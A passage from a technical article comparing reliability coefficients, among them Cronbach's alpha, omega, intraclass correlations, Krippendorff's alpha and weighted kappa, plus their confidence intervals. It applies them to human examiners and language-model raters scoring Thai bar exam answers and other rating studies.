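Savalei and Reise (2019), in *Don't Forget the Model in Your Model-based Reliability Coefficients*, replied that McNeish exaggerates how far alpha differs from omega, its main alternative, when all the items measure one thing. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* reports that alpha is too low by at most a few hundredths in simulations where the items come close to measuring one thing. In a late article with Richard Shavelson, Cronbach dismissed this small downward bias as inconsequential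 and rejected the interpretation of alpha as a lower bound on reliability.

Sijtsma later defended alpha. He and Pfadt argue that a slightly low estimate is a useful safeguard, because people who publish a test have an interest in reporting high reliability. Some alternatives overestimate reliability. Sijtsma's earlier article had favoured the greatest lower bound, which is the lowest reliability compatible with the observed covariances, but chance patterns in a sample tend to inflate it. Sijtsma and Pfadt cite simulations in which between 78% and 100% of the estimates from this method and a related one exceeded the true reliability.

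Alpha computed from a sample tends to slightly underestimate alpha in the population. By a formula that Sijtsma and Pfadt quote, a panel with a population alpha of 0.90 would average about 0.88 across repeated samples of 15 texts, assuming normally distributed scores and raters who respond equally to quality. Alpha from any single sample can be well above or below that average, so it needs a confidence interval.

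More surprisingly, they reply that correlated errors do not invalidate the lower-bound theorem, because classical test theory counts every repeatable influence as part of the true score. If noise disturbs a group halfway through a test, the scores from that session have their own reliability, and alpha is a lower bound for it. On this view, critics who say alpha is too high have switched to a different definition of reliability, one that counts only the influence of the quality the test is supposed to measure.

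This defence is consistent, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a panel would give the same scores again. It helps little in choosing between models and people as raters. If three models all reward long answers, their shared preference for length counts as part of the true score under this defence, not as error, and a high alpha then correctly describes how repeatable a biased score is. Alpha cannot detect the problem, whether the analyst calls it correlated error or poor validity.

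### Omega as the alternative

Omega drops the requirement that all raters respond equally to quality. The analyst first fits a factor model, which treats each rater's scores as a shared factor multiplied by that rater's own *loading*, plus error. The loading, *λ*, is the number of points by which a rater's expected score rises when the shared factor rises by one standard deviation. With *ψ* for each rater's error variance, the simplest version is:

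omega = (Σ*λ*)² / [(Σ*λ*)² + Σ*ψ*]

If all the loadings are equal, omega equals alpha. Otherwise it is higher, provided the errors are unrelated.

For three raters, the three covariances determine the three loadings exactly. The examiners' loadings are 1.72 points for A, 1.48 for B and 1.08 for C, and omega is 0.74, compared with an alpha of 0.73. For the models, omega and alpha are both 0.91. Researchers have long disputed which coefficient to use, but the choice changes the values in this table by at most about 0.01.

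The examiners' figure is also questionable. In the fitted model, the shared factor accounts for a variance of 2.20 in B's scores, but their total variance is only 2.10, so B's error variance is negative, which is impossible for a real rater. This may be due to chance in a sample of only fifteen answers, or the examiners' scores may not fit a single shared factor, which would not be surprising given their dispute over the grading regulation. With three raters, the model has no degrees of freedom left to test the fit, so omega is not a safer choice than alpha here.

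Omega is more useful in larger panels, but the analyst has to choose a version. *Your Coefficient Alpha Is Probably Wrong, but Which Coefficient Omega Is Right?* is a tutorial on that choice. One version, omega hierarchical, allows for smaller factors that only some raters share and counts only the general factor as reliable variance. It could separate a preference common to one vendor's models from what the whole panel agrees on. But a mistake shared by every model would end up in the general factor and be counted as reliable variance. McNeish acknowledges that ordinary omega, like alpha, is also too high when errors are positively correlated.

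### The 0.7 and 0.9 thresholds

Researchers often call an alpha of at least 0.7 acceptable. *Measuring the positive psychological well-being of people with rheumatoid arthritis* applies that rule to a questionnaire on vitality, for example, but adds a second coefficient because of the debate about alpha. Sijtsma and Pfadt mention 0.8 or 0.9 as a common target for tests used to diagnose individuals.

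The mean pairwise correlation that a panel needs to reach a fixed alpha threshold depends strongly on the number of raters. This table gives the required correlation for each threshold, calculated from the formula for standardised alpha.

| Raters in the panel | Needed for 0.7 | Needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 26 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

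A panel of 26 models could pass the 0.7 threshold even if their scores hardly correlate. In *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, Cortina (1993) showed the same effect for tests by calculating alpha for hypothetical tests that varied in number of questions, average correlation and number of unrelated dimensions.

The examiners' 0.73 passes the lower threshold and the models' 0.91 passes the higher one. The standard error of measurement shows more clearly what these values mean for a candidate. If alpha equals the reliability, the typical random error is about 0.9 points out of 10 in the average of the three examiners' marks and 1.5 points in one examiner's mark. For the models, the figures are 0.4 and 0.8. An error of 0.9 points may be tolerable in a study that compares the average scores of large groups, but it is serious for a candidate close to the pass mark, even though many researchers would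 call an alpha of 0.73 acceptable.

A very high alpha is not always desirable. *Coefficient Alpha*, a study with educational data, warns that it can reflect a long test, near-duplicate questions or a narrow view of what the test should cover. In a panel of raters, closely related models are the equivalent of near-duplicate questions. Adding a fourth model that almost copies one of the first three raises alpha but adds very little new judgement.

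### Alpha within one rater

Some studies of LLM raters calculate Cronbach's alpha separately for each rater, using a table with a row for each student and a column for each task or trait scored. A high value means that students who get high scores from a rater on one task or trait also tend to get high scores from the same rater on the others, so this alpha does not measure agreement between raters.

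Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, used alpha this way. Thirty American college students of Mandarin each wrote two story narrations and two email replies for tasks from the AP Chinese exam. Two certified human raters and ten language models, all since superseded, scored the 120 pieces. Each piece received a holistic score from 0 to 6 and separate trait scores for task completion, delivery and language use. One of the human raters, R1, had given the models scoring instructions and examples.

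The table includes both human raters, the two models with the highest holistic alphas and the model with the lowest. The last column is an estimate, based on the published figures, of each rater's alpha for twelve scores. It is calculated by applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the average of the rater's alphas for the three separate traits, which have four scores each.

| Rater | Holistic scores (4) | Trait scores (12) | Predicted for 12 trait scores |
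|---|---|---|---|
| Human R1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Human R2 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The best models were about as consistent across tasks as the more consistent of the two human raters. But with only 30 students and four tasks, differences of a few hundredths in alpha mean little. All twelve raters have a higher alpha for the twelve trait scores than for the four holistic ones, mainly because there are more trait scores. Gemini 2.0 would pass the 0.7 threshold on the trait scores but fall well below it on the holistic ones.

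These values are not a substitute for alpha across raters. A rater who scored only the length of each piece could have a high alpha if some students always write more than others. A low alpha may reflect the students rather than the rater, because students may do well at stories and badly at emails. But all the raters scored the same pieces, so this variation alone cannot explain why Gemini 2.0 had an alpha of 0.35 and ChatGPT 4o had 0.81. In this study, the more consistent models also tended to agree better with the human raters, as measured by a separate coefficient.

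A further problem with trait scores is the *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression of a text influences the score for every trait. A rater who admires a student's vocabulary may also give a generous mark for task completion, even if the student left out half of the required content. The trait scores then share an error, which raises alpha just as an error shared by several raters does.

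An extreme case shows how large the inflation can be. Suppose a rater with R1's holistic alpha of 0.71 wrote each holistic score down three times, once for each trait, instead of judging the traits. The twelve scores would contain no more information than the original four, and their total would be no more reliable, but their alpha would be 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 that R1 obtained by scoring the traits separately.

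The data from Jiao and colleagues are consistent with such an effect. For all twelve raters, alpha for the trait scores is higher than the separate traits predict, by about 0.02 for R2 and ChatGPT 4o and by 0.18 for Gemini 2.0. This happens when three scores for the same piece have more in common than scores for different pieces. A halo effect would produce that pattern, but so would real differences between pieces, since a student who understands one task unusually well may do better on all three traits. Jiao and colleagues tested for severity and for a tendency to stay in the middle of the scale, but neither test can separate these explanations. Requesting each trait score separately would help, because when a model gives all three scores in one reply, the earlier scores are part of its input for the later ones.

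## Raters who rank texts alike but give different scores

Correlations and Cronbach's alpha don't measure how severe a rater is, but severity can decide who passes an exam. The Thai bar exam's conventional pass mark is half the available marks. If each answer needed 5 out of 10 to pass, Examiner A, who gives the lowest marks on average, would fail six of the fifteen answers, Examiner B three and Examiner C one.

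Severity also matters when several raters divide a batch of texts between them and their scores are pooled into one ranking. A text scored by a harsh rater drops below equally good texts scored by lenient ones. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) simulated this in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, using 140 English essays, nearly all by second-language learners. Twelve raters had each scored every essay on eleven scales. For overall quality, an individual rater's scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.788 with a severity-adjusted average of the twelve. When the researchers picked one rater at random for each essay, the correlation fell to 0.775. It fell by 0.01 to 0.05 on all eleven scales. This loss is small, but correlations calculated separately for each rater do not measure it.

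### Separating severity from other error

An *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the variance between texts divided by the sum of that variance and whatever variance the analyst counts as error. The calculation starts with three mean squares from an analysis of variance. For *n* texts and *k* raters:

- MS(texts) is *k* times the variance of the texts' average scores.
- MS(raters) is *n* times the variance of the raters' average scores.
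- MS(error) is the sum of the squared remainders divided by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1).

A remainder is the difference between the mark an examiner gave and the mark expected from the averages. Answer 1 averages 5.33 across the examiners, A's marks average 4.67, and all 45 marks average 5.77. The expected mark from A for answer 1 is therefore 5.33 + 4.67 − 5.77, or 4.23. A gave it 1, so the remainder is −3.23.

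*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) derives what each mean square estimates. MS(error) estimates the remaining variance alone, MS(texts) estimates that variance plus *k* times the variance between texts, and MS(raters) estimates it plus *n* times the variance in severity. Subtracting MS(error) from MS(texts) and dividing by *k* therefore estimates the variance between texts, and subtracting it from MS(raters) and dividing by *n* estimates the variance in severity. The values below come from the published score table.

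| | Examiners | Models |
|---|---|---|
| MS(texts) | 8.24 | 6.58 |
| MS(raters) | 13.62 | 0.29 |
| MS(error) | 2.22 | 0.60 |
| **Variance between texts** | **2.00** | **1.99** |
| **Variance in severity** | **0.76** | **−0.02** |
| **Remaining variance** | **2.22** | **0.60** |

A true variance cannot be negative, but an estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance, as the models' −0.02 did. This estimate means the three models' averages are as close as one would expect from raters of equal severity.

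### The ICC family

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of ICC. When the same raters score every text, the choice of form depends mainly on whether to count differences in severity between raters as error, and whether people will use one rater's score or the panel's average. These two decisions lead to four coefficients, which have the same numerator, MS(texts) − MS(error), and differ only in the denominator.

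| Coefficient | Denominator |
|---|---|
| ICC(C,1): consistency, one rater | MS(texts) + (*k* − 1) × MS(error) |
| ICC(C,*k*): consistency, average | MS(texts) |
| ICC(A,1): absolute agreement, one rater | MS(texts) + (*k* − 1) × MS(error) + (*k*/*n*) × [MS(raters) − MS(error)] |
| ICC(A,*k*): absolute agreement, average | MS(texts) + [MS(raters) − MS(error)]/*n* |

Many papers use an older notation in which ICC(2,1) stands for ICC(A,1) and ICC(3,1) for ICC(C,1).

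ICC(C,*k*) is identical to Cronbach's alpha, as *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes. The variance of the summed scores equals *k* × MS(texts), and the variances of the individual raters' scores add up to MS(texts) + (*k* − 1) × MS(error). Substituting both into the formula for alpha gives [MS(texts) − MS(error)]/MS(texts). For the examiners this is (8.24 − 2.22)/8.24, or 0.73, the same value as before.

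The consistency ICC is stricter than Pearson's correlation. Koo and Li explain that it measures how closely one rater's scores match another's plus a constant, so it allows for a difference in severity but not in spread. If one judge always gives three times the other's mark, Pearson's correlation is 1 but ICC(C,1) is only 0.60. The examiners have a mean Pearson correlation of 0.60 but an ICC(C,1) of 0.47 because A's marks spread about twice as widely as the others'.

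Statisticians disagree about whether an analyst may treat the raters as *fixed*, meaning that only those raters' scores are of interest. Koo and Li allow it when that is true, but ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that researchers should rarely, if ever, do it. A benchmark that will always use the same three models is a plausible exception. Koo and Li's formulas give the same coefficient either way, but treating the models as fixed rules out conclusions about other models.

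### Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same text. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table, regardless of text or rater. The examiners' marks for answer 1 were 1, 7 and 8, so the squared differences are 36, 49 and 1. Averaging over all fifteen answers gives an observed disagreement of 5.97. The 45 marks form 990 pairs, with an average squared difference of 9.31. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 5.97/9.31, or 0.36. For the models it is 1 − 1.17/4.98, or 0.77.

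A value of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means that two scores for the same text differ as much as two scores picked at random. A negative value means they differ more than that. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report −0.34 for the examiners' marks on the five answers to the second question.

Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that this version of the coefficient estimates the ICC from the *one-way* model, which has no separate term for severity, so every difference between raters counts as error. The coefficient also works with other kinds of data. For unordered labels, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant", the squared difference is replaced by 1 if two labels differ and 0 if they match. The coefficient can also be calculated when some scores are missing, since any text with at least two scores can contribute.

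Weighted kappa, a coefficient for two raters, also compares observed with expected disagreement, usually giving larger differences more weight. The expected disagreement is calculated by pairing every score by one rater with every score by the other. For A and B, with squared differences as weights, the observed disagreement is 7.80 and the expected disagreement is 12.56, so kappa is 0.38. Their Pearson correlation is 0.61. The difference in spread alone would reduce kappa from that value to 0.49, and A's lower average reduces it further to 0.38.

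Akarajaradwong and colleagues report mean kappas of 0.47 for the examiners and 0.71 for the models, after rounding all scores to whole points. Rounding affects the kappas of raters who use half points, and it lowers the kappa between Claude and GPT from 0.80 to 0.63. For example, Claude gave answer 11 a 5.5 and GPT gave it a 4.5. Rounding half points to the nearest even number, which reproduces the published value, changes these scores to 6 and 4 and doubles the difference.

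### Why the examiners' figure falls from 0.73 to 0.36

| Coefficient | Examiners | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha, or ICC(C,*k*) | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| ICC(C,1) | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| ICC(A,1) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| One-way ICC for one rater | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 | 0.77 |

About 70% of the fall in the examiners' coefficient comes from using one examiner's scores instead of the average of three, which is unrelated to severity. Counting severity as error lowers the coefficient by another 0.07, from 0.47 to 0.40.

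The next 0.03 is also due to severity, but indirectly. The one-way model assumes that each text had its own raters, in which case differences in severity would make the texts' averages vary more. The formula corrects for this by removing a share of the severity variance from the variance between texts. But the same three examiners marked all fifteen answers, so there was nothing to correct. For this reason, Liljequist and colleagues advise against the one-way ICC when raters differ in severity. The last 0.01 arises because Krippendorff's alpha estimates the total variance slightly differently, as *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) explains.

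The models' reliability coefficient falls from 0.91 to 0.77 when it is calculated for one rater instead of an average of raters. Counting severity as error then makes almost no difference, because the models' average scores only range from 5.93 to 6.20. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating the one-way, consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs together as a check. If the three are nearly equal, as they are for the models, severity is unimportant. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, as it is for the examiners, the raters differ in severity and a report should give both.

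A's lower average mark accounts for less than a third of the models' lead over the examiners in Krippendorff's alpha. Adding 1.65 points to every one of A's marks would bring A's average level with the others' (ignoring the top of the scale), but it would raise the examiners' alpha only from 0.36 to 0.49. A's severity varied between answers. A gave answers 6 and 7 the same marks as B and C did, gave answers 14 and 15 higher marks than either, and gave the first three answers between 4 and 7 points less. An ICC counts only A's average difference as severity and puts the rest into the remaining variance.

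As with the other coefficients, most of the gap comes from those first three answers, which account for 72% of the examiners' observed disagreement. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues exclude them, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

The choice of coefficient also affects how reliable the raters appear. Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, though they apply these labels to the confidence interval rather than the estimate alone. Going by the estimates, the examiners are moderate on ICC(C,*k*) and poor on ICC(A,1), while the models are excellent on ICC(C,*k*) and good on ICC(A,1). ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers who want to defend a rating method could pick the most favorable coefficient. Comparing the models' ICC(C,*k*) of 0.91 with the examiners' ICC(A,1) of 0.36 would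 be close to doing that.

### Agreement at the pass mark

Raters can have a high ICC for absolute agreement and still make different pass/fail decisions. If the pass mark for a single answer were 5, Claude would fail five of the fifteen answers, Gemini four and GPT only one, although their average scores are nearly equal. GPT's scores are less spread out, and it gave two of the weaker answers exactly 5. Two models would make the same decision in 69% of comparisons, and two examiners in 78%.

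Raising the pass mark to 5.5 reverses the result, with 78% for the models and 64% for the examiners. Fifteen answers are too few to say which panel decides more consistently. But an exam board that cares mainly about who passes should measure agreement at its own pass mark, since an ICC gives no special weight to scores near that mark.

### Severity in two other studies

Raters can differ in severity far more than the Thai examiners did. *Building from Scratch* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to build databases of legal terms in Chinese, Japanese and English. Five experts rated nine models' databases on five criteria. The table shows the published coefficients and ICC(C,1), calculated here from Cronbach's alpha with the Spearman–Brown formula.

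| Criterion | Cronbach's alpha | ICC(C,1) | ICC(A,1) | ICC(A,*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.758 | 0.39 | 0.061 | 0.244 |
| Consistency | 0.727 | 0.35 | 0.144 | 0.458 |
| Completeness | 0.747 | 0.37 | 0.062 | 0.248 |
| Professionalism | 0.387 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| Translation quality | 0.773 | 0.41 | 0.072 | 0.280 |

Four of the five alphas would pass the usual 0.7 threshold, yet no ICC(A,1) is above 0.144. Meng and colleagues conclude that the experts ranked the databases fairly consistently but used the rating scale differently, and the coefficients support this. For coverage, the coefficient halves when it describes one expert rather than the whole panel, then falls to about a sixth of that when severity counts as error. Severity accounts for roughly 60% to 87% of the total variance, depending on the criterion, compared with 15% for the Thai examiners. The share could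 be this large because the experts differed greatly in severity or because the nine databases were similar in quality, and the coefficients alone do not show which.

The same study shows that language models can differ in severity too. DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, scored the nine databases out of 100. Their overall scores had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 and an ICC(C,1) of 0.75, but an ICC(A,1) of only 0.17, because Gemini gave scores about 21 points lower on average than the other two. With a pass mark of 80, DeepSeek would pass all nine databases, GPT seven and Gemini none. Yet Gemini's scores had the highest correlation with the experts' averages, at 0.88 compared with 0.84 for GPT and 0.82 for DeepSeek, though differences that small mean little with nine databases. Language models' averages are therefore not always as close as they were in the bar exam.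 The Thai regulation may have helped to keep those averages close by tying each tier to a range of points.

Bannò and colleagues analyzed essays from a public collection in which 80 trained raters scored every essay. The collection's curator had reported Cronbach's alpha, which is insensitive to systematic differences in how severely raters score. Bannò and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha instead, for that reason and because it suits ordered categories and missing scores. Computed over all 80 raters, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.30 across the eleven scales.

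Their explanation is correct but leaves out panel size. The average of 80 raters has a reliability of about 0.97 if each rater's reliability is 0.30, and about 0.94 if it is only 0.17. Much of the difference between the two coefficients therefore arises because one describes a single rater and the other describes the average of 80.

The researchers used a Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity separately from the quality of the essays. They kept the 12 raters whose scores fitted the model acceptably on every scale, and Krippendorff's alpha rose to between 0.41 and 0.58. A uniformly harsh rater can still fit the model, since it allows for severity, so the selection mainly removed raters whose scores were erratic or unusually predictable. The final reference scores combine all 12 raters' scores and adjust for severity. The low single-rater values therefore understate how reliable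 the reference scores are, but they show how reliable one rater's unadjusted score would be for a learner.

### Choosing a coefficient

| Question | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Do two raters put the texts in the same order? | Spearman's correlation |
| If one rater scores every text, how reliably do the scores separate the texts? | ICC(C,1) |
| If the whole panel scores every text, how reliably do its averages separate them? | ICC(C,*k*), or Cronbach's alpha |
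| Can one rater's score stand for another's, at a pass mark or in a pooled ranking? | ICC(A,1) |
| Can one panel's average stand for another panel's at a pass mark? | ICC(A,*k*) |
| Do raters give the same scores or labels when some are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Do two raters choose the same category, if near misses count for less? | Weighted kappa |

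## Confidence intervals and tests of the difference between panels

The coefficients for the Thai bar exam all come from the same fifteen answers. Another fifteen answers would have given different values, and a confidence interval estimates how different they might be. If the study were repeated many times, a procedure for calculating 95% intervals should produce intervals that include the true value 95% of the time. The proportion that actually include it is the procedure's *coverage*. With only a few texts, coverage can be well below 95%, so the choice of procedure matters.

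### Fisher's z for one correlation

Fisher's *z*, the conversion used earlier to average correlations, also gives an interval for a single Pearson correlation. Its advantage is that the standard error of *z* depends only on the number of texts, *n*:

standard error of *z* = 1/√(*n* − 3)

Examiners B and C correlate at 0.75, which converts to a *z* of 0.973. With 15 texts, the standard error is 1/√12, or 0.289, and 1.96 standard errors are 0.566. The 95% confidence interval for *z* therefore runs from 0.407 to 1.539, which converts back to correlations of 0.39 to 0.91. For A and C, who correlate at 0.43, the interval runs from just below zero to 0.77.

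The interval narrows slowly as the number of texts grows. If B and C had marked 100 answers and still correlated at 0.75, the interval would run from 0.65 to 0.82. The method applies to one pair of raters at a time and assumes that their scores are roughly normally distributed. The interval for the mean of several pairwise correlations has no equally simple formula, because the pairs share raters.

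### Feldt's interval for Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha equals 1 − MS(error)/MS(texts), so 1 − alpha is a ratio of two mean squares. Ratios of this kind follow a known distribution, the *F* distribution, if the scores are normal. Feldt, Woodruff and Salih (1987), in *Statistical inference for coefficient alpha*, summarise the resulting theory. For *n* texts and *k* raters, the limits are:

lower limit = 1 − (1 − alpha) × *F*(0.975)

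upper limit = 1 − (1 − alpha) × *F*(0.025)

*F*(0.975) and *F*(0.025) are the values that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the *F* distribution with *n* − 1 and (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1) degrees of freedom. With 15 texts (*n*) and three raters (*k*), the degrees of freedom are 14 and 28, and the two values are 2.37 and 0.364.

| | Alpha | 1 − alpha | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 0.73 | 0.270 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
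| Models | 0.91 | 0.092 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The examiners' alpha could be far below the usual 0.7 threshold or as high as 0.9. Both panels scored the same number of texts, but the examiners' interval is nearly three times as wide as the models' because the width is proportional to 1 − alpha.

Besides normal scores, the theory requires independent errors with the same variance throughout the table, according to *A Test of the Hypothesis That Cronbach's Alpha Reliability Coefficient* (Feldt, 1980). The examiners' marks probably violate the equal-variance assumption, since A's vary about four times as much as B's or C's. In simulations from *Asymptotically Distribution-Free (ADF) Interval Estimation of Coefficient Alpha*, normal-theory intervals became less accurate when skewness or excess kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) was greater than 1. None of the six raters' scores exceeds either limit.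 The paper offers an alternative that does not assume normality, but recommends it for samples of more than 100, so it would not help here.

### Resampling the texts

The bootstrap replaces the theoretical distribution with one built from the data, and it works for any coefficient. For two panels that scored the same texts, the steps are:

1. Draw 15 rows from the score table at random with replacement, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all. Keep the six scores in each row together.
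2. Calculate the coefficient for the examiners' columns and for the models' columns, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times.
4. Sort the results for each panel and for the difference, and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% as the limits.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues used 5,000 resamples to calculate confidence intervals for Krippendorff's alpha. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' abilities in second-language education, used 500 for both Krippendorff's and Cronbach's alpha. Using more resamples reduces random variation in the interval limits but adds no information about texts that nobody scored.

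| Krippendorff's alpha | Estimate | Bootstrap interval | Jackknife interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.71 | −0.16 to 0.87 |
| Models | 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.91 | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Models minus examiners | 0.41 | 0.03 to 0.76 | −0.04 to 0.86 |

The bootstrap intervals are the published ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report a difference of 0.39 between the models' coefficient (0.77) and the examiners' (0.36). Subtracting the two gives 0.41, so the reported figure may be an average over the resamples. The models' coefficient was higher in 98.5% of resamples.

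The examiners' interval is wide mainly because their coefficient depends so much on the three answers that A marked harshly. About 4% of resamples contain none of those answers, and about 6% contain six or more copies of them.

Even these wide intervals may be too narrow. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against bootstrap intervals for small samples. In 2021, Hughes reported that the bootstrap Krippendorff recommends can produce 95% intervals that contain the true value only 74% of the time. Hughes preferred a version that resamples the texts but keeps the expected disagreement at its original value. A year later, in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, Hughes rejected that version too, because the expected disagreement is an estimate that varies from sample to sample. Recalculating it in each resample improved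 coverage considerably but still left it much too low. The simulated tables each held 64 scores, and one layout, with 16 texts and four raters, is close to the size of the Thai table.

Hughes blames the repeated rows. A resample of 15 texts contains fewer than ten different ones on average, so its scores tend to vary less than the original scores do. The paper recommends the *jackknife* instead, which removes one text at a time and recalculates the coefficient:

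standard error = √[(*n* − 1)/*n* × Σ(coefficient without text *i* − mean of these coefficients)²]

In Hughes's simulations, jackknife intervals based on a less biased estimate of the coefficient had close to the intended coverage. The last column of the table above applies a simpler jackknife to the published scores, using the ordinary Krippendorff's alpha and a *t* distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. The standard errors are 0.24 for the examiners, 0.11 for the models and 0.21 for the difference. The interval for the difference now barely includes zero. The models' lead in this sample is large, but the evidence that it would hold for other answers is weaker than the published interval suggests.

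### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the question

The bootstrap intervals for the two panels overlap between 0.54 and 0.71, but the bootstrap interval for their difference excludes zero. These results are compatible. Suppose two independent estimates have margins of error of 0.3 and 0.4. Their intervals overlap unless the estimates are more than 0.7 apart, but the margin of error for the difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. A gap of 0.6 would therefore be statistically significant even though the intervals overlap.

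When both panels score the same texts, the difference between their coefficients is usually more precise than if they scored different texts, because a text can raise or lower both coefficients together. For example, all six raters gave answer 6 a 9 or a 10. Removing it lowers Krippendorff's alpha from 0.36 to 0.23 for the examiners and from 0.77 to 0.67 for the models, but the difference changes only from 0.41 to 0.44. The jackknife interval for the difference is −0.04 to 0.86, and treating the panels as independent would widen it to −0.16 to 0.98.

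The bootstrap has to calculate both coefficients, and their difference, from the same resampled rows, because drawing separate rows for the examiners and the models would discard the link between the two coefficients. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) follows the same principle, using paired resampling to compare models tested on the same items.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also report the coefficients with each answer left out in turn. The examiners' coefficient stays between 0.23 and 0.49 and the models' between 0.67 and 0.82. The ranges do not overlap, so no single answer explains the whole gap. They are much narrower than confidence intervals, however, because removing one of fifteen answers changes a sample far less than collecting fifteen new ones would.

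### Testing two alphas from the same texts

For Cronbach's alpha there are formal tests of whether two coefficients are equal. Feldt had published a test for independent samples in 1969, but with shared texts it is too conservative, so it misses real differences too often. The 1980 paper adapts it. The test starts from the ratio

*W* = (1 − smaller alpha)/(1 − larger alpha)

and one version converts this into a *t* statistic with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *r* is the correlation between the two panels' summed scores:

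*t* = (*W* − 1) × √(*n* − 2) / √[4*W*(1 − *r*²)]

For the bar exam, *W* is 0.270/0.092, or 2.94, and the panels' sums correlate at 0.784. These values give a *t* of 3.28 with 13 degrees of freedom and a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.006, which looks like strong evidence of a difference.

However, the test is unsuitable for a table this small. *W* depends on how much the panels' summed scores vary and on their error mean squares. Feldt ignores chance variation in the ratio of the error mean squares, which is reasonable for tests with many questions and many examinees. With 15 texts and three raters, that ratio is very uncertain. The variance of its logarithm is about 0.14, more than the 0.11 from the part that the test takes into account. Including both variances reduces the test statistic to about 2.1, at the edge of significance. This correction is rough, but it agrees with the jackknife.

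Alsawalmeh and Feldt (1994), in *A Modification of Feldt's Test*, state that the earlier tests need at least 1,000 scores per table (texts multiplied by raters). Their modified test keeps false positives under control with as few as two or three raters and 50 texts, so they recommend it for comparing panels of raters. The Thai panels each have only 45 scores from 15 texts, which is too few for either the earlier tests or the modified one. Diedenhofen (2016), in *Statistical Comparisons of Two or more Alpha Coefficients*, provides free software for the unmodified tests and for Feldt's intervals. The software calculates a result for a table of any size, so the user has to check whether the table is large enough.

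A sample of 100 people can be too small to detect a modest difference between alphas. In Feldt's example, the same 100 people take two tests with alphas of 0.80 and 0.72, and their scores on the two tests correlate at 0.50. The resulting *t* of 1.93 falls just short of significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

### Other examiners and other models

The bootstrap resamples the texts but keeps the raters fixed, so Examiners A, B and C are in all 5,000 resamples. Its intervals therefore apply to other answers of the same kind, but not to other examiners or models. Extending them to other raters would require treating the raters as a sample too.

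For the examiners, the difference could be very large. Akarajaradwong and colleagues recalculated Krippendorff's alpha with one rater left out at a time.

| Examiner left out | Remaining two | Model left out | Remaining two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | Claude | 0.79 |
| B | 0.22 | Gemini | 0.80 |
| C | 0.33 | GPT | 0.73 |

Krippendorff's alpha describes the reliability of a single rater, so values for two raters can be compared with values for three. Without A, the examiners are about as reliable as the models. The researchers also tried all 20 panels of three that can be formed from the six raters. The coefficients are between 0.30 and 0.49 for the ten panels that include A, and between 0.63 and 0.77 for the ten that don't. A panel's reliability on these answers therefore depends far more on whether it includes A than on how many of its members are people.

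Replacing A with Claude raises the examiners' coefficient to 0.72, with a bootstrap interval for the increase of 0.04 to 0.63. This is reasonable evidence that A marks differently from Claude on answers like these, but little evidence about Thai examiners as a group. If one examiner in three marks like A, the exact 95% interval for the share of all examiners who do so is 1% to 91%, even if the three were chosen at random. If the true share were near 1%, most panels would have no such outlier and the models' lead might disappear, whereas if it were near 91%, A's strict reading would be the normal one.

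The bootstrap cannot simply resample the raters as well as the texts. With three raters, only two in nine resamples would contain all of them. The rest would contain at least one rater more than once, and a rater agrees perfectly with their own duplicate. Feldt's formula allows for sampled raters, but only under restrictive assumptions about how alike they are. *Toward More Robust Inferential Procedures for Coefficient Alpha* (2000) cites work by Barchard and Hakstian showing that such methods are not robust when both texts and raters are samples and the raters differ in ways that these assumptions rule out.

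Collecting more texts does not solve this problem. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that language models gave to the answers of competing AI systems. Anand wanted to know how reliably the scores separate the systems, not the individual answers. The main sources of error in a system's average score are:

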